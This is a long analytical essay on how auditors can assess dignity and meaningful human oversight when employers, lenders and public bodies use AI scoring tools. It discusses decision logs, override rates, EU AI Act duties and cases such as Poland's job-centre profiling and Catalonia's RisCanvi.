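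In everyday speech, dignity often means the experience of being respected. Fritts and Cabrera, in *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem*, examine a worry among personnel professionals that algorithms will "dehumanize" hiring, and applicants who complain of feeling like a number probably mean something similar. Questionnaires can record this experience, but it can mislead about how the applicant was treated. A warm email may leave an applicant feeling respected when nobody has read her answers, and someone else may feel humiliated after a full and honest hearing.

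### What dignity adds to fairness, accuracy, privacy and autonomy

A sceptic might suspect that dignity is just another name for values that auditors already know how to check. If so, a decision process that respects those values cannot fail on dignity.

Suppose the employer collected everyone's written answers, threw them away and drew names from a hat. Every applicant would have the same chance, so the draw would be fair in one sense, but the employer would be treating their work with contempt. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* distinguishes the distribution of benefits and punishments from respect, which concerns how people regard one another. Statistical fairness measures would not detect the contempt. Some only compare error rates between groups, which presupposes that the organisation may decide by generalising, as *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial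 Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) points out. Fairness and dignity overlap when a process treats a group as inferior. Orwat cites German legal scholars who regard racial discrimination as a violation of dignity in itself.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that when a decision could seriously harm someone, respecting their dignity requires "respectful deliberation" that weighs their own circumstances. It does not require a decision in their favour. Whether a rejection respects the person's dignity therefore doesn't depend on whether it is correct.

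Privacy mainly concerns who may know or use what about a person. An insurer might protect a customer's privacy by encrypting her medical records and letting only one employee read them, but that employee could still offend her dignity by writing "hysterical" on the file. A thief who steals a laptop full of records breaches the customers' privacy, but the insurer has not shown contempt for anyone. Germany's constitutional court still based people's right to control their personal data partly on dignity.

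Autonomy is the concept closest to dignity, but the two differ. Waldron discusses the philosopher James Griffin, who bases dignity on the human capacity to choose what to make of one's life. Yet a care-home resident with advanced dementia can make few such choices, and staff still wrong her if they talk about her in front of her as though she weren't there. Free choice doesn't always protect dignity either, since an applicant who badly needs work may agree to a humiliating test.

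### Four hard cases

An applicant whom the tool scores red receives a one-line refusal, with no reasons and no way to respond. Any competent recruiter would also have rejected her. On Waldron's account, the employer still owed her attention to her point of view and did not give it. Schaber's test is less decisive, since the applicant might reasonably have agreed to a quick automated sift if the employer had described it honestly. She may not even mind. *The Right to be an Exception* sensibly suggests matching the level of consideration to the risk of harm. A short, true reason and a second look on request may be enough for a missed first interview, but an agency should hold a hearing before it ends someone's disability benefit.

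A bank clerk might offer a customer a chair and kindly explain that the computer has refused his loan. The customer would probably say in a survey that the bank had treated him with respect, and a bank that relied on surveys alone would count the conversation as a success. The clerk's kindness is better than rudeness, but he has no view on the loan and no power over it, so the customer's circumstances never reach anyone who could act on them. Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a person who only reports an AI system's output does not take responsibility for the judgement, and so fails to recognise the person it concerns.

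A woman with a foreign accent who has failed five interviews and suspects prejudice may reasonably prefer to have a machine score her written answers. Waldron quotes South Africa's Constitutional Court as saying that discrimination assaults a group's dignity by assuming the group is inferior. If she is right about the interviewers, they threaten her dignity more than the software does, although the software may have learned the same prejudice from past hiring decisions. Her case counts against banning automated decisions, which would override her choice. Laws differ on this, and Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), finds that a right to a human decision may take the form of a ban, an opt-out or an appeal. The last two would leave the choice with her.

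In the last case, a lender's software approves a loan in four seconds, and nobody at the lender reads the application. The borrower has what she asked for, so she has nothing to dispute. Orwat reports Martini and Nink's view that automated official decisions threaten a person's standing only when they impose adverse consequences without an adequate chance to contest them. That seems right for lenders too, but not every approval is wholly favourable. If the borrower asked for £10,000 at the advertised 7 per cent and received £6,000 at 19 per cent, the lender has partly refused her, and an auditor should count her among the refusals.

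### Does every fully automated decision violate dignity?

The claim that dignity requires a human decision is older than modern AI. Shany traces the right to a human decision to a French law of 1978, and lists among its justifications the worry that algorithms judge people's "data shadows" instead of the people themselves. According to Orwat, two commentators on the EU's 1995 data protection directive explained its rule on automated decisions by arguing that judging someone's personality by computer from stored data alone would degrade that person to a mere object.

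Susienka has written one of the fullest recent defences of this position, but claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, especially where a relationship already exists, as between a judge and a defendant or a doctor and a patient. A more ambitious version, covering every significant decision, would run as follows:

1. A significant decision respects a person's dignity only if it rests on consideration of that person as an individual.
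2. Only a moral agent, who grasps what the decision means for the person and takes responsibility for it, can give such consideration.
3. An AI system is not a moral agent.
4. In a fully automated decision, no human considers the person before the decision takes effect.
5. Every fully automated significant decision therefore violates the dignity of the person affected.

Premise 1 rules out too much. A state pension starts at a fixed age, and a clerk who refuses it to someone a year too young has not insulted them by ignoring their life story. Human recruiters generalise too, such as when they reject everyone without a degree. A defender could adopt a weaker requirement from Benjamin Eidelson, which Orwat describes. On this view, a decision-maker treats someone as an individual by giving proper weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how that person has shaped their own life,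 and by not disparaging their ability to choose. A tool that scored applicants by postcode would fail this requirement, but a tool that assessed their written answers might partly meet it. Susienka supports the stronger version by claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, which is an overstatement. If nine in ten similar borrowers default, a lender has learned something about the next one, even if it would be wrong to decide on that evidence alone.

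The argument depends mostly on the claim that only a moral agent can give proper consideration. Susienka holds that when a decision seriously affects someone's life, a person must "bear the moral weight" of it, even if the decision is correct. But many affected people would care more about whether what they say can change the result. A claimant whose benefits were stopped by mistake would probably prefer a machine that corrects the mistake to an official who only regrets it. The comparison is also between machines and an ideal official, whereas a manager who has 72 seconds for each application is unlikely to bear much moral weight.

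The legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks we should aim for "better machines rather than their substitution with humans", a view that The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) endorses. This is a good answer to people who complain about machine errors, but Susienka's complaint also applies to correct decisions. A talk listed on OxTalks, Oxford University's events site, suggests a more direct reply. It treats the wish to be judged by an agent who can grasp moral reasons as a separate justification from dignity, and premise 2 arguably conflates the two.

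Premise 3 is fairly safe for now. AI systems can write a considerate reply to a letter about a hospital stay, and Susienka accepts that many have rudimentary features of agency, but an applicant cannot hold one to account. Susienka adds that they lack self-consciousness and shared vulnerability, though the argument may not need this. The stronger objection is that someone else can take responsibility for the decisions, as a lender's board does when it publishes a lending rule and answers for its results. Susienka could reply that the board has never thought about this borrower, but that reply depends on premise 1.

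Premise 4 is close to a definition, though *The right to human decision* (2026) warns that hybrid systems will blur the line between human and AI decisions. The premise's weak point is timing. Software might refuse a loan, and a manager might hear the borrower's account and reverse the refusal two hours later. Orwat cites the legal scholar Höfling, who would ask whether such compensating mechanisms still secure a person's standing. Sometimes they plausibly do, but they come too late for a benefits claimant whose rent was due before the review.

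The automated approval is a counterexample to the conclusion as it stands. A narrower conclusion survives these objections better: a fully automated decision violates dignity when it significantly harms someone who has no real chance to be heard, in time, by a person able to change the decision. Adam-Prassl (2026) is more critical, concluding in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the right has failed on every rationale, including dignity, and would instead involve people before, after and above the automated process. An auditor can accept the narrower conclusion and still follow that advice by looking for protections at several stages, not only for a reviewer in the middle.

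### Counting violations instead of scoring dignity

Kant provides the main objection to a single dignity score, which a deployer may want for its annual report. In a passage quoted in Against Professional Philosophy's *Digital Technology Only Within the Limits of Human Dignity* (2022), he says that anything with a price has an equivalent that can replace it, while what has dignity has no equivalent. On this view, dignity constrains how an organisation may treat people, and a score wrongly allows the organisation to trade one person's treatment against another's.

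Suppose our employer rates itself out of 100 for courtesy, speed and giving reasons, and scores 95, 90 and 20, an average of about 68. The next year it sends friendlier emails more quickly but gives fewer reasons, and scores 100, 100 and 10. The average rises to 70, although more applicants don't know why the employer rejected them.

Courts have struggled with the concept too. According to Waldron, the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2008 to stop using dignity as its test for discrimination because the notion was "abstract and subjective". Waldron blames some pedantic academic articles, but the court also said that the test had become an extra burden on people bringing claims. An audit could create the same burden, so the deployer should have to show how it treated applicants, rather than applicants having to prove that they lost their dignity.

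People can recognise violations of dignity without measuring dignity itself, which is a good reply to the scoring objection. International law already forbids degrading treatment of prisoners, and Waldron considers whether such specific bans need only a "retail" theory and no grand account. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) approaches dignity through the ways an organisation can violate it, such as treating someone as exchangeable or making them superfluous. *Normative Challenges* says that nobody has yet worked out the features needed to assess AI's risks to dignity, but suggests candidates, including humiliation, manipulation and the conditions for consent. In *Personal Data as a Human Right*, Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) propose auditable checklists together with limits that a person's nominal consent cannot lift.

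Any such list will leave something out, as the employer's five claims do. A clean audit therefore shows only that the auditor found none of the listed violations, not that the employer treated everyone with dignity.

A constraint seems to allow no exceptions, yet an auditor usually has to allow a few. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 applicants received no notice because an email server failed. The auditor can reasonably conclude that the employer's notice system worked over the year, but the employer still owes each of the 40 an apology and a fresh chance.

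### Five criteria an auditor can check

The employer's claims 4 and 5 already promise notice, a reason and a second look. These criteria are stricter, and the last one limits what the tool may infer:

1. Notice: before anyone submits an answer, the employer tells them that an AI tool will score it, what qualities the tool assesses and what part a person will play.
2. Reasons: the employer gives everyone it rejects the main reasons that actually led to the rejection, in enough detail to contest them.
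3. A chance to be heard: anyone who disputes a rejection can add facts or arguments while the result can still change, and receives a reply that answers them.
4. Access: the applicant can reach a person who did not make the first decision and can change the result without a superior's approval.
5. Inferences: the tool does not infer emotions, mental health or moral character, and the employer attaches no demeaning label to anyone.

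Notice lets people prepare. Waldron quotes the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought that judging people by unpublished laws was an affront to their dignity as responsible agents. Scoring applicants on qualities they weren't told about is a minor version of the same wrong. An auditor can check what the website displayed and when. But notice does not give applicants an alternative, and those who need the job will click "continue" whatever the page says.

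The auditor can test the reasons by comparing a sample of rejection letters with the scores and notes behind them. If 4,000 people were given the same sentence as their reason, the employer probably did not draw it from their applications. This criterion does not assess whether a reason is a good one. "Your answers were shorter than those of our longest-serving staff" might be true and specific but still be a poor ground for refusing someone a job.

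To check whether people had a chance to be heard, the auditor can take a sample of challenges, identify the main point in each, and look for an answer to it in the reply. Reviewing challenges can take an employer much less time than reading every application properly. If 300 rejected applicants a year asked for a second look and each took 20 minutes, the employer would need 100 hours instead of about 833. But this saving depends on most people never asking, and the criterion does not cover those who stay silent. Orwat warns that people must first find out about an automated decision and then justify their challenge, which may deter them from using their rights.

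An auditor can test access by sending trial requests through the public contact form and checking whether the person who replies has system permission to change a result. This person must also meet the conditions for a meaningful reviewer. The criterion does not cover willingness, so a manager could meet it by having full power to reverse rejections, yet never consider doing so.

The limit on inferences applies even when the inferences are correct. Orwat describes systems built to infer emotions, character traits and mental states, and argues that an accurate profile can still be a problem if it overrides people's control over how others see them. Reinhardt argues in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* that the wrong lies in distinctions that demean people. An auditor can inspect the tool's inputs and outputs, and look for dashboard labels such as "low integrity". A degrading inference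 with an innocent name is much harder to find. A score for "energy" might closely track depression without anyone intending it, and the auditor would need health data that the employer should not collect to discover this.

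## What records can and cannot prove

An auditor who wants to know whether managers considered each applicant, or whether rejected applicants received true reasons, will usually start by asking for documents. Employers that use AI in hiring tend to have plenty, from policies and job descriptions to software logs, but many of these documents prove less than their titles suggest. The PCAOB is still right to rank inspecting documents above questioning staff, since a manager who handled 400 applications last year will remember few of them.

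### What each record can show

A record can be evidence of what the organisation intended, how it designed its safeguards, whether staff operated them, or what effect they had on decisions and people. Most records cover only one or two of these, and even an accurate record can mislead.

| Record | What it mainly shows | How it could be true yet misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Intention | It tells managers to review every score, but few managers have read it. |
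| Role descriptions | Design | They let managers override any score, but managers who do so get worse ratings. |
| Training records | Design, and operation of the training itself | Every manager passed a course that taught them where to click, but not which errors the tool makes. |
| Workload records | Design and some operation | Managers had five minutes per application on average, but spent almost none of it on red applicants. |
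| Impact assessment | Intention and design | It foresees automation bias and promises monthly checks, which nobody carried out. |
| Decision log | Operation | It records that managers opened all the answers, because the software opens them automatically. |
| Override log with reasons | Operation and some effect | It gives a good reason for each of 40 overrides, but all 40 concern green applicants. |
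| Incident file | Effect | It is empty, because nobody counts a wrongly rejected applicant as an incident. |
| Appeal file | Effect | Everyone who appealed got a careful reply, but the rejection email didn't mention appeals. |

Averages are often misleading because they don't show how managers divided their time. Suppose our employer gives its managers more hours, so that it can truthfully claim an average of five minutes per application, or 50,000 minutes a year. Managers could spend 20 minutes on each of the 1,000 greens, 9 minutes on each of the 3,000 ambers and 30 seconds on each of the 6,000 reds, and the average would still be five minutes. The auditor should ask for the hours broken down by colour.

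The auditor also needs to check dates. The training file may show that all 25 managers completed the course during the year. But if six of them had been reviewing applications since January and took the course only in June, claim 2, that every reviewer had completed the training, is false for their first five months. The auditor can discover this only by comparing the training file with the decision log. Other records can be checked against each other in the same way. If a job description gives managers authority to override, the software permissions should match it, and if the impact assessment commits the organisation to monthly checks, there should be twelve sets of results for the year.

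A missing record is harder to interpret. If the employer has no override log, its managers may still have overridden the tool hundreds of times, so the auditor can't conclude that they never did. But the employer has no basis for saying that they overrode it.

Some organisations barely distinguish the record of a review from the record of a decision. The State of Oregon, in *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), accepts existing approvals, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket, as enough human review in many cases, and calls for a separate review log only "if deemed appropriate". Oregon's example is a low-risk internal use, and the state wants more detailed review requirements for riskier ones. A sign-off is probably enough evidence for a staff newsletter, but in hiring it would have the same limitation as the 10,000 logged clicks, because it would record a decision without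 showing whether anyone had properly reviewed it.

### What a log must capture at the time

Some facts about a decision are available only while someone is making it. Phiri's discussion on a European Commission forum, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that the override happened, but it may not be able to show what was on the clinician's screen, which version of the model made the recommendation, or whether the clinician could still intervene. Phiri and at least one other participant are promoting their own record-keeping frameworks, so their impression that few organisations keep this evidence deserves some caution. The basic point is still sound, and an entry from our employer's log illustrates it. The applicant is fictional.

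| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Applicant | 4817 (a code; the name is in a separate file) |
| AI version and settings | Version 3.2; any score below 50 is red |
| AI output | 46, red; 9 March, 09:02:11 |
| Reviewer | Manager 17 |
| What he saw first | Dashboard with the red label; 10 March, 14:05:10 |
| What he saw next | Full text of all her answers, from 14:06:02 |
| His own view | "Advance. Dealt well with an angry customer."; 14:10:31 |
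| Final decision | Reject; 14:11:04 |
| Reason | "Low score for resilience" |

The entry satisfies claim 1, since the answers were on the manager's screen for about five minutes before he decided. But it is still worrying that he first thought the applicant should advance, then rejected her 33 seconds later and gave the tool's score as his reason. An override log would not include this case, because the final decision agreed with the red label. If he had written that she lacked a driving licence the job requires, the same change of mind would look sensible. The auditor therefore needs both his first view and his reason for changing it.

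The times also show the order of events. The red label had been in front of the manager for more than five minutes when he wrote down his view, so the tool may have influenced even that view. If the employer has managers write a provisional answer before they see the label, the log should record when each happened.

The AI version matters because the provider may change the tool. Suppose that after an update in June, the tool would score the same answers 54, which is amber. An auditor who ran applicant 4817 through it in January would wrongly conclude that the manager had rejected an amber candidate. The settings matter just as much, because lowering the red threshold from 50 to 45 would also have made her amber. COSO, a body funded by five accounting, finance and audit associations, recommends in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) that organisations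 keep a version history of prompts and thresholds and require documented approval for changes. COSO also warns that generative AI is probabilistic. Even an unchanged model may give a different answer the second time, so the log has to store the original output as well as the means of producing it.

An auditor can easily be wrong about what a reviewer saw. Someone who opened the bank's file a year later would find the borrower's letter about the hospital stay and reasonably assume that the loan officer had read it, even though it never appeared on her screen. A saved copy of the screen, or a record of which fields the software displayed, would prevent this mistake.

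The reviewer's own view is probably the hardest part to recover. By the time an auditor interviews manager 17, he will have seen hundreds of other applications and will know the outcome of this one. He may sincerely remember having doubts about her from the start. A note from 14:10:31 is much better evidence, provided he wrote it himself. If the software offers "I agree with the score" as a default answer, the employer will soon have thousands of notes recording views that the reviewers never held.

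Even when every field in a log is filled in, the auditor should first check that no applications are missing. If the website received 10,000 applications and the log contains 9,700, the auditor has to find the other 300 before drawing a sample, because a sample from the log cannot include them. The auditor should also submit a few trial applications and see what the log records when a manager ignores one. This would expose software that loads the next applicant's answers in the background and logs them as opened. Finally, the auditor should check who can edit the entries. COSO advises organisations to separate the people who configure an AI system from those who approve its outputs, and for similar reasons managers should not be able to change the log of their own reviews.

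### What the checklists and standards ask for

Regulators and standards bodies have begun to list the records they expect, but they concentrate on different parts of the process. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's toolkit for AI audits, covers the reviewer well. The ICO expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, and also to log review decisions in general, with the considerations behind them. The general log is more useful because it would include applicant 4817. The ICO also looks for manageable caseloads, appropriate qualifications and training, and job descriptions that reflect the reviewers' reporting lines.

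In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a longer list, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It includes a matrix of the competences each role needs, a maximum workload per shift, a task description that explicitly mentions the power to override, and a record of how often reviewers disagree with one another. Under the checklist, institutions should also analyse all overrides and audit a set share of their decision logs, for example 10 per cent, with different types of outcome in the sample. Our employer would therefore audit 1,000 entries, including red applicants as well as successful ones.

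Most items on the EDPS list check whether something exists, so an institution could tick the box for a workload limit even if it set the limit at 500 decisions a day. The EDPS describes the checklist as a self-assessment aid that is not designed to be a formal compliance tool. An auditor can use it to decide which files to request, but a completed copy shows only how the institution assesses itself. The ICO and the EDPS also suggest testing reviewers with deliberately wrong outputs, which would produce better evidence than most of the paperwork. Neither list includes a check that reviewers record a view before they see the AI's recommendation.

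COSO's guidance covers generative AI and takes many of its examples from accounting, but it gives the most detail on what technical information the log should contain. It recommends keeping prompts, inputs, outputs, sources, model versions and any confidence scores. For forecasts and judgements, it also recommends recording contrary information when a reviewer disagrees with the AI.

COSO adjusts the amount of evidence according to whether the organisation relies on the AI. Suppose AI software matches accounting entries to invoices. If a manager approves the matches after looking only at the software's output, the company is relying on the AI and needs full records of its configuration. If someone matches the items again independently and documents that work, COSO allows proportionately less evidence about the AI. The distinction is useful in hiring, but employers could easily misuse it.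 Our employer would say it needs few records of the tool because its managers make their own decisions. It would first have to show that managers do the work again, but they never opened the files of 5,700 red applicants.

Two draft European standards, both released for comment in 2026, should eventually give more detail. National standards bodies received the logging draft, prEN 18229-1, in May as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It carries a warning against calling it a European Standard. The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and it groups the events to log by purpose, such as detecting hazardous situations and helping the deployer monitor the system. In its contents list, only the part on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, has a heading for the people involved in review.

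DIN, the German standards body, published the oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The headings include retrospective review, testing for automation bias, and functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output. The headings on the reviewer's independence and on documenting the review are again under remote biometric identification. The general clauses may still help with hiring tools, but an employer that waits for these standards to specify its decision log may not get that specification.

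Auditors who cite the drafts should give the date as well as the number. In December 2025, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, still described prEN 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight together. The standards committee has since divided this material into separate parts.

Organisations already use ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems. It requires them to document their AI policy, staff competence, risk and impact assessments, and internal audits. An annex adds a control on keeping event logs, at least while the AI system is in use, though organisations can exclude annex controls if they justify doing so. A certificate under this standard is reasonable evidence that somebody manages the employer's AI systematically, but it provides very little evidence about whether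 manager 17 read a particular application.

The EU AI Act will also require deployers to keep logs, but the minimum period is too short for an annual audit. Under Article 26, deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as they control those logs and unless other law provides otherwise. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, includes this duty, which starts to apply to hiring in December 2027. If our employer deletes entries after six months and the auditor arrives on 1 February, the log will go back only to 1 August, and about 5,800 of the previous year's 10,000 applications will be missing. The employer could agree to keep entries for longer, or the auditor could draw a sample every quarter.

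The logs that Article 26 covers may also leave out what managers do. If managers read answers and make decisions in the employer's own recruitment software, the AI system may log only that it received some text and returned a score. The employer could keep every log the Act requires and still not know which managers opened which answers.

### Impact assessments under Article 27

Article 27 of the Act will require some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover our employer, a private company that provides no public service, but it would cover a public hospital that used the same tool to hire nurses.

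Article 27 requires the deployer to describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they might suffer. The deployer must also explain how human oversight will work and what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. It sends this information to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. It must update the description when the facts change, but it doesn't have to report later on whether the oversight worked, so the auditor has to compare these plans with the logs.

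The auditor may also need two documents to read the full assessment, because the Act, as amended in 2026, lets deployers refer to sections of an existing data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them. Some deployers may never have to write the assessment required by the Act. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the Act's duties apply to a high-risk system already in use on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A bank that adopted a credit tool in the summer of 2027 and did not significantly change its design might therefore be exempt indefinitely.

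It is also unclear what a good assessment looks like. The EU's AI Office must produce a template questionnaire, but *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint that suggests a way to involve affected people, reported that none existed yet. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, explains that the duty to carry out these assessments was a compromise the European Parliament won in negotiations over a law mainly about product safety. Companies had experience of human rights assessments in other fields but little with AI, and Mantelero calls the design of suitable models the "elephant in the room" of the Act. Until such models exist, two competent assessors could examine the same benefits system and reach different views of its risks.

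*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns deployers against treating the assessment as a checklist. The assessment should inform the decision to deploy a system, not justify that decision afterwards. An auditor can test this fairly easily by looking for changes the deployer made because of the assessment. If a hospital signed the contract in March, completed the assessment in May and changed nothing, the assessment was probably a justification. A deployer might occasionally have planned so well that nothing needed to change, but it should then be able to show which alternatives it considered.

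### What companies publish about oversight

Applicants and investors seldom see an organisation's internal records, so they have to rely on what it publishes. The share of S&P 500 companies making disclosures about AI rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters, but companies publish evidence of human oversight much less often.

The best recent figures come from *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, which covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Of these, 40 per cent reported oversight of AI by the board or a committee, but only 12.4 per cent reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. *Responsible AI in practice* suggests that companies find it easier to set up and announce a committee than to describe their everyday processes. Only 15.4 per cent said they could trace a system's ethical impacts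 to a responsible person or organisation, and 2.7 per cent reported a formal register of their AI models. A company without a register would struggle to say which version of a tool had scored a particular applicant.

The survey also found that 72 per cent of companies reported no impact assessment for AI. Of the 836 that reported one, 28.7 per cent also had a published policy on human oversight. The survey's figures imply a rate of only about 6 per cent among all the other companies. Assessing the risks may lead companies to write oversight policies, or some companies may simply publish more than others.

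These numbers measure disclosure, and actual practice could be better or worse. A language model read the companies' public documents and filled in an answer only where the text was explicit, so a company that keeps an excellent override log but never mentions it in public would count among the 87.6 per cent without a reported policy. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. The sample also over-represents large companies, which tended to report more governance than small ones, so the figures may overstate what is typical of business as a whole.

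For an auditor, the more serious limitation is that a published policy is evidence only of what an organisation intends. Our employer could probably be counted in the 12.4 per cent by moving the sentence on its careers page into a document called "AI policy".

### What good logs cost

Storing 10,000 log entries costs almost nothing, but writing them takes managers' time. If recording a provisional view takes one minute, managers will spend about 167 hours a year on this alone, compared with the 200 hours the employer currently allots to the entire review. COSO sensibly recommends documentation in proportion to what is at stake, with the goal of "traceability, not paperwork". The employer can't save much time on writing reasons, because claim 4 promises one to every rejected applicant. It could have the software record versions, screens and times for every application, and require provisional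 views on a random tenth, which would take about 17 hours. But managers would know when a view is required, and may read those applications more carefully than the rest.

The log also records in detail how each manager works. It shows when manager 17 opened an application, how long it stayed on his screen and how often he disagreed with the tool. The EDPS lists operators' average reaction time among the things to measure under interface design, where slow reactions might indicate a confusing screen. A line manager could use the same number to make people work faster. Staff who expect this will adapt, perhaps by leaving applications open while they do something else, or by agreeing with the tool to avoid having to explain a disagreement. The surveillance would then make the log less reliable as evidence, as well as being unpleasant for the managers.

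The EDPS says that failures should lead to systemic reviews, "not scapegoating", and that operators should be able to halt a system without fear of reprisal. Our employer could follow that advice by giving line managers only team totals and letting the auditor see individual entries under code numbers. The codes would offer limited protection in a team of 25, because colleagues may well remember who was working on the afternoon of 10 March.

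Applicants have privacy interests too. Their answers may mention an illness or a divorce, and a manager's hurried notes about them may be more sensitive than the answers. A log that copies all this creates a second file that could leak, and keeping it longer for the auditor increases the risk. The employer can reduce the risk by linking to the answers in the log instead of copying them, and by deleting both the log and the answers on a fixed date after the audit.

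The EDPS also suggests masking sensitive data that reviewers don't strictly need. This makes sense for a hiring manager who has no use for a date of birth, but some decisions depend on the sensitive fact. If a bank masked all health information, its loan officer would again miss the letter about the hospital stay, this time because of a privacy safeguard. The log should record what the software hid, so that an auditor doesn't blame the officer for ignoring a letter she couldn't read.

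## What override rates and review times show

If an employer keeps a complete log, an auditor can calculate the override rate, which is the share of the AI tool's outputs that managers change or reject. People quote this figure more often than any other about human review. It depends on the quality of both the tool and the review, so a low rate alone can't settle a dispute between an employer who says the tool is accurate and a critic who says managers are rubber-stamping its outputs.

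### Two employers with the same rate

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a tool recommends either rejecting or advancing each of 10,000 applicants, and that each recommendation is either right or wrong. The rate then depends on three quantities:

override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the AI's error rate, h is the share of its errors that reviewers override, and f is the share of its correct outputs that they override. Good reviewers have a high h and a low f. The table compares two invented employers.

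| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors (e) | 200 (2%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Errors that reviewers override (h) | 180 (90%) | 100 (5%) |
| Correct outputs that reviewers override (f) | 20 of 9,800 (0.2%) | 100 of 8,000 (1.25%) |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| AI errors that survive | 20 | 1,900 |
| Wrong final decisions | 40 | 2,000 |

Both employers would report a rate of 2 per cent. The last row is higher than the one above it because overriding a correct output produces a new error. In case B, the managers corrected 100 mistakes and introduced 100 new ones, so the employer had as many wrong decisions as if it had followed the tool every time.

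An override can also be unfair. A manager who overrides an AI to reject a well-qualified applicant because of her accent adds as much to the override rate as one who spots a mistake. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study by the European Commission's research service of 1,400 professionals and their decisions in recruitment and lending. They were no more inclined to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't.

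The override rate is still useful if the auditor has an independent estimate of how often the tool is wrong. Reviewers must override the tool to correct an error, so h can be no higher than the override rate divided by e. If the tool is wrong about 10 per cent of applicants and managers override 2 per cent of its outputs, they catch at most a fifth of its errors, and only if every override is right. In Claim 3, our employer says that its managers corrected at least 80 per cent of the errors in a test. With a 2 per cent override rate, they could match that in their daily work only if the tool were wrong about 2.5 per cent of applicants or fewer.

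If managers overrode none of 10,000 recommendations, either the tool made no mistakes, which few auditors would believe, or the managers missed them all. An override rate of 40 per cent would suggest that the tool is poor or that managers are disregarding a good one.

To tell cases A and B apart, an auditor has to examine outputs that managers accepted. An auditor who read only the overrides would find that 90 per cent were right in case A and 50 per cent in case B. That difference is a warning, but the auditor could not tell from it that managers had accepted 1,900 errors in case B. Managers accepted 9,800 outputs in each case. If an experienced recruiter independently judged a random 100 of these from each case, about 19 would be wrong in case B and most likely none in case A. This check depends on the recruiter being right, which is one reason to test reviewers with planted errors as well.

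### Poland's job centres

The best-known override rates come from public bodies and describe systems that governments have since abolished or changed. In 2014, Poland's job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. Counsellors could change the result. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that they did so for 0.58 per cent of profiles, and that 49.3 per cent of counsellors had done so at least once. The two figures are compatible because there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor on average, so 0.58 per cent comes to between one and two changes for each counsellor.

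The low rate probably reflects working conditions more than the software's accuracy. Counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article from a group that studies automated decisions, says that most staff lacked time to consider the results in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. But none of these accounts measures how often the software was wrong, so h remains unknown.

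The override rate also didn't capture some of the counsellors' influence. The software worked partly from interview answers, which counsellors had to match to preset options. There were 22 options for obstacles to finding work, none of them homelessness. One counsellor chose "too much competition" for some homeless people and a different option for others. Counsellors could affect a profile in this way before the software calculated it, without recording an override. This was hardly a safeguard for the unemployed people, who couldn't see or correct what the counsellor had ticked.

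Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year.

### RisCanvi and the problem of hindsight

Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 finding that officials disagree with the system only 3.2 per cent of the time. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a Catalan official puts agreement at 95 per cent or more. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, an outside audit, reports changes to the system's estimates in less than 5 per cent of cases.

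Unusually, there are also figures on how RisCanvi's predictions turned out. According to an official report from 2014, it had rated 77 per cent of the inmates who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57 per cent of those who did not as low risk. Only 18 per cent of the inmates it rated medium or high risk reoffended. Together, these figures imply that about 109 in every 1,000 inmates reoffended and that RisCanvi misclassified about 408, made up of 25 reoffenders it rated low risk and 383 other inmates it rated medium or high risk. Officials disagree with RisCanvi 3.2 per cent of the time, so they change 32 results in every 1,000. Even if every change were right, they would correct only about 8 per cent of the mistakes.

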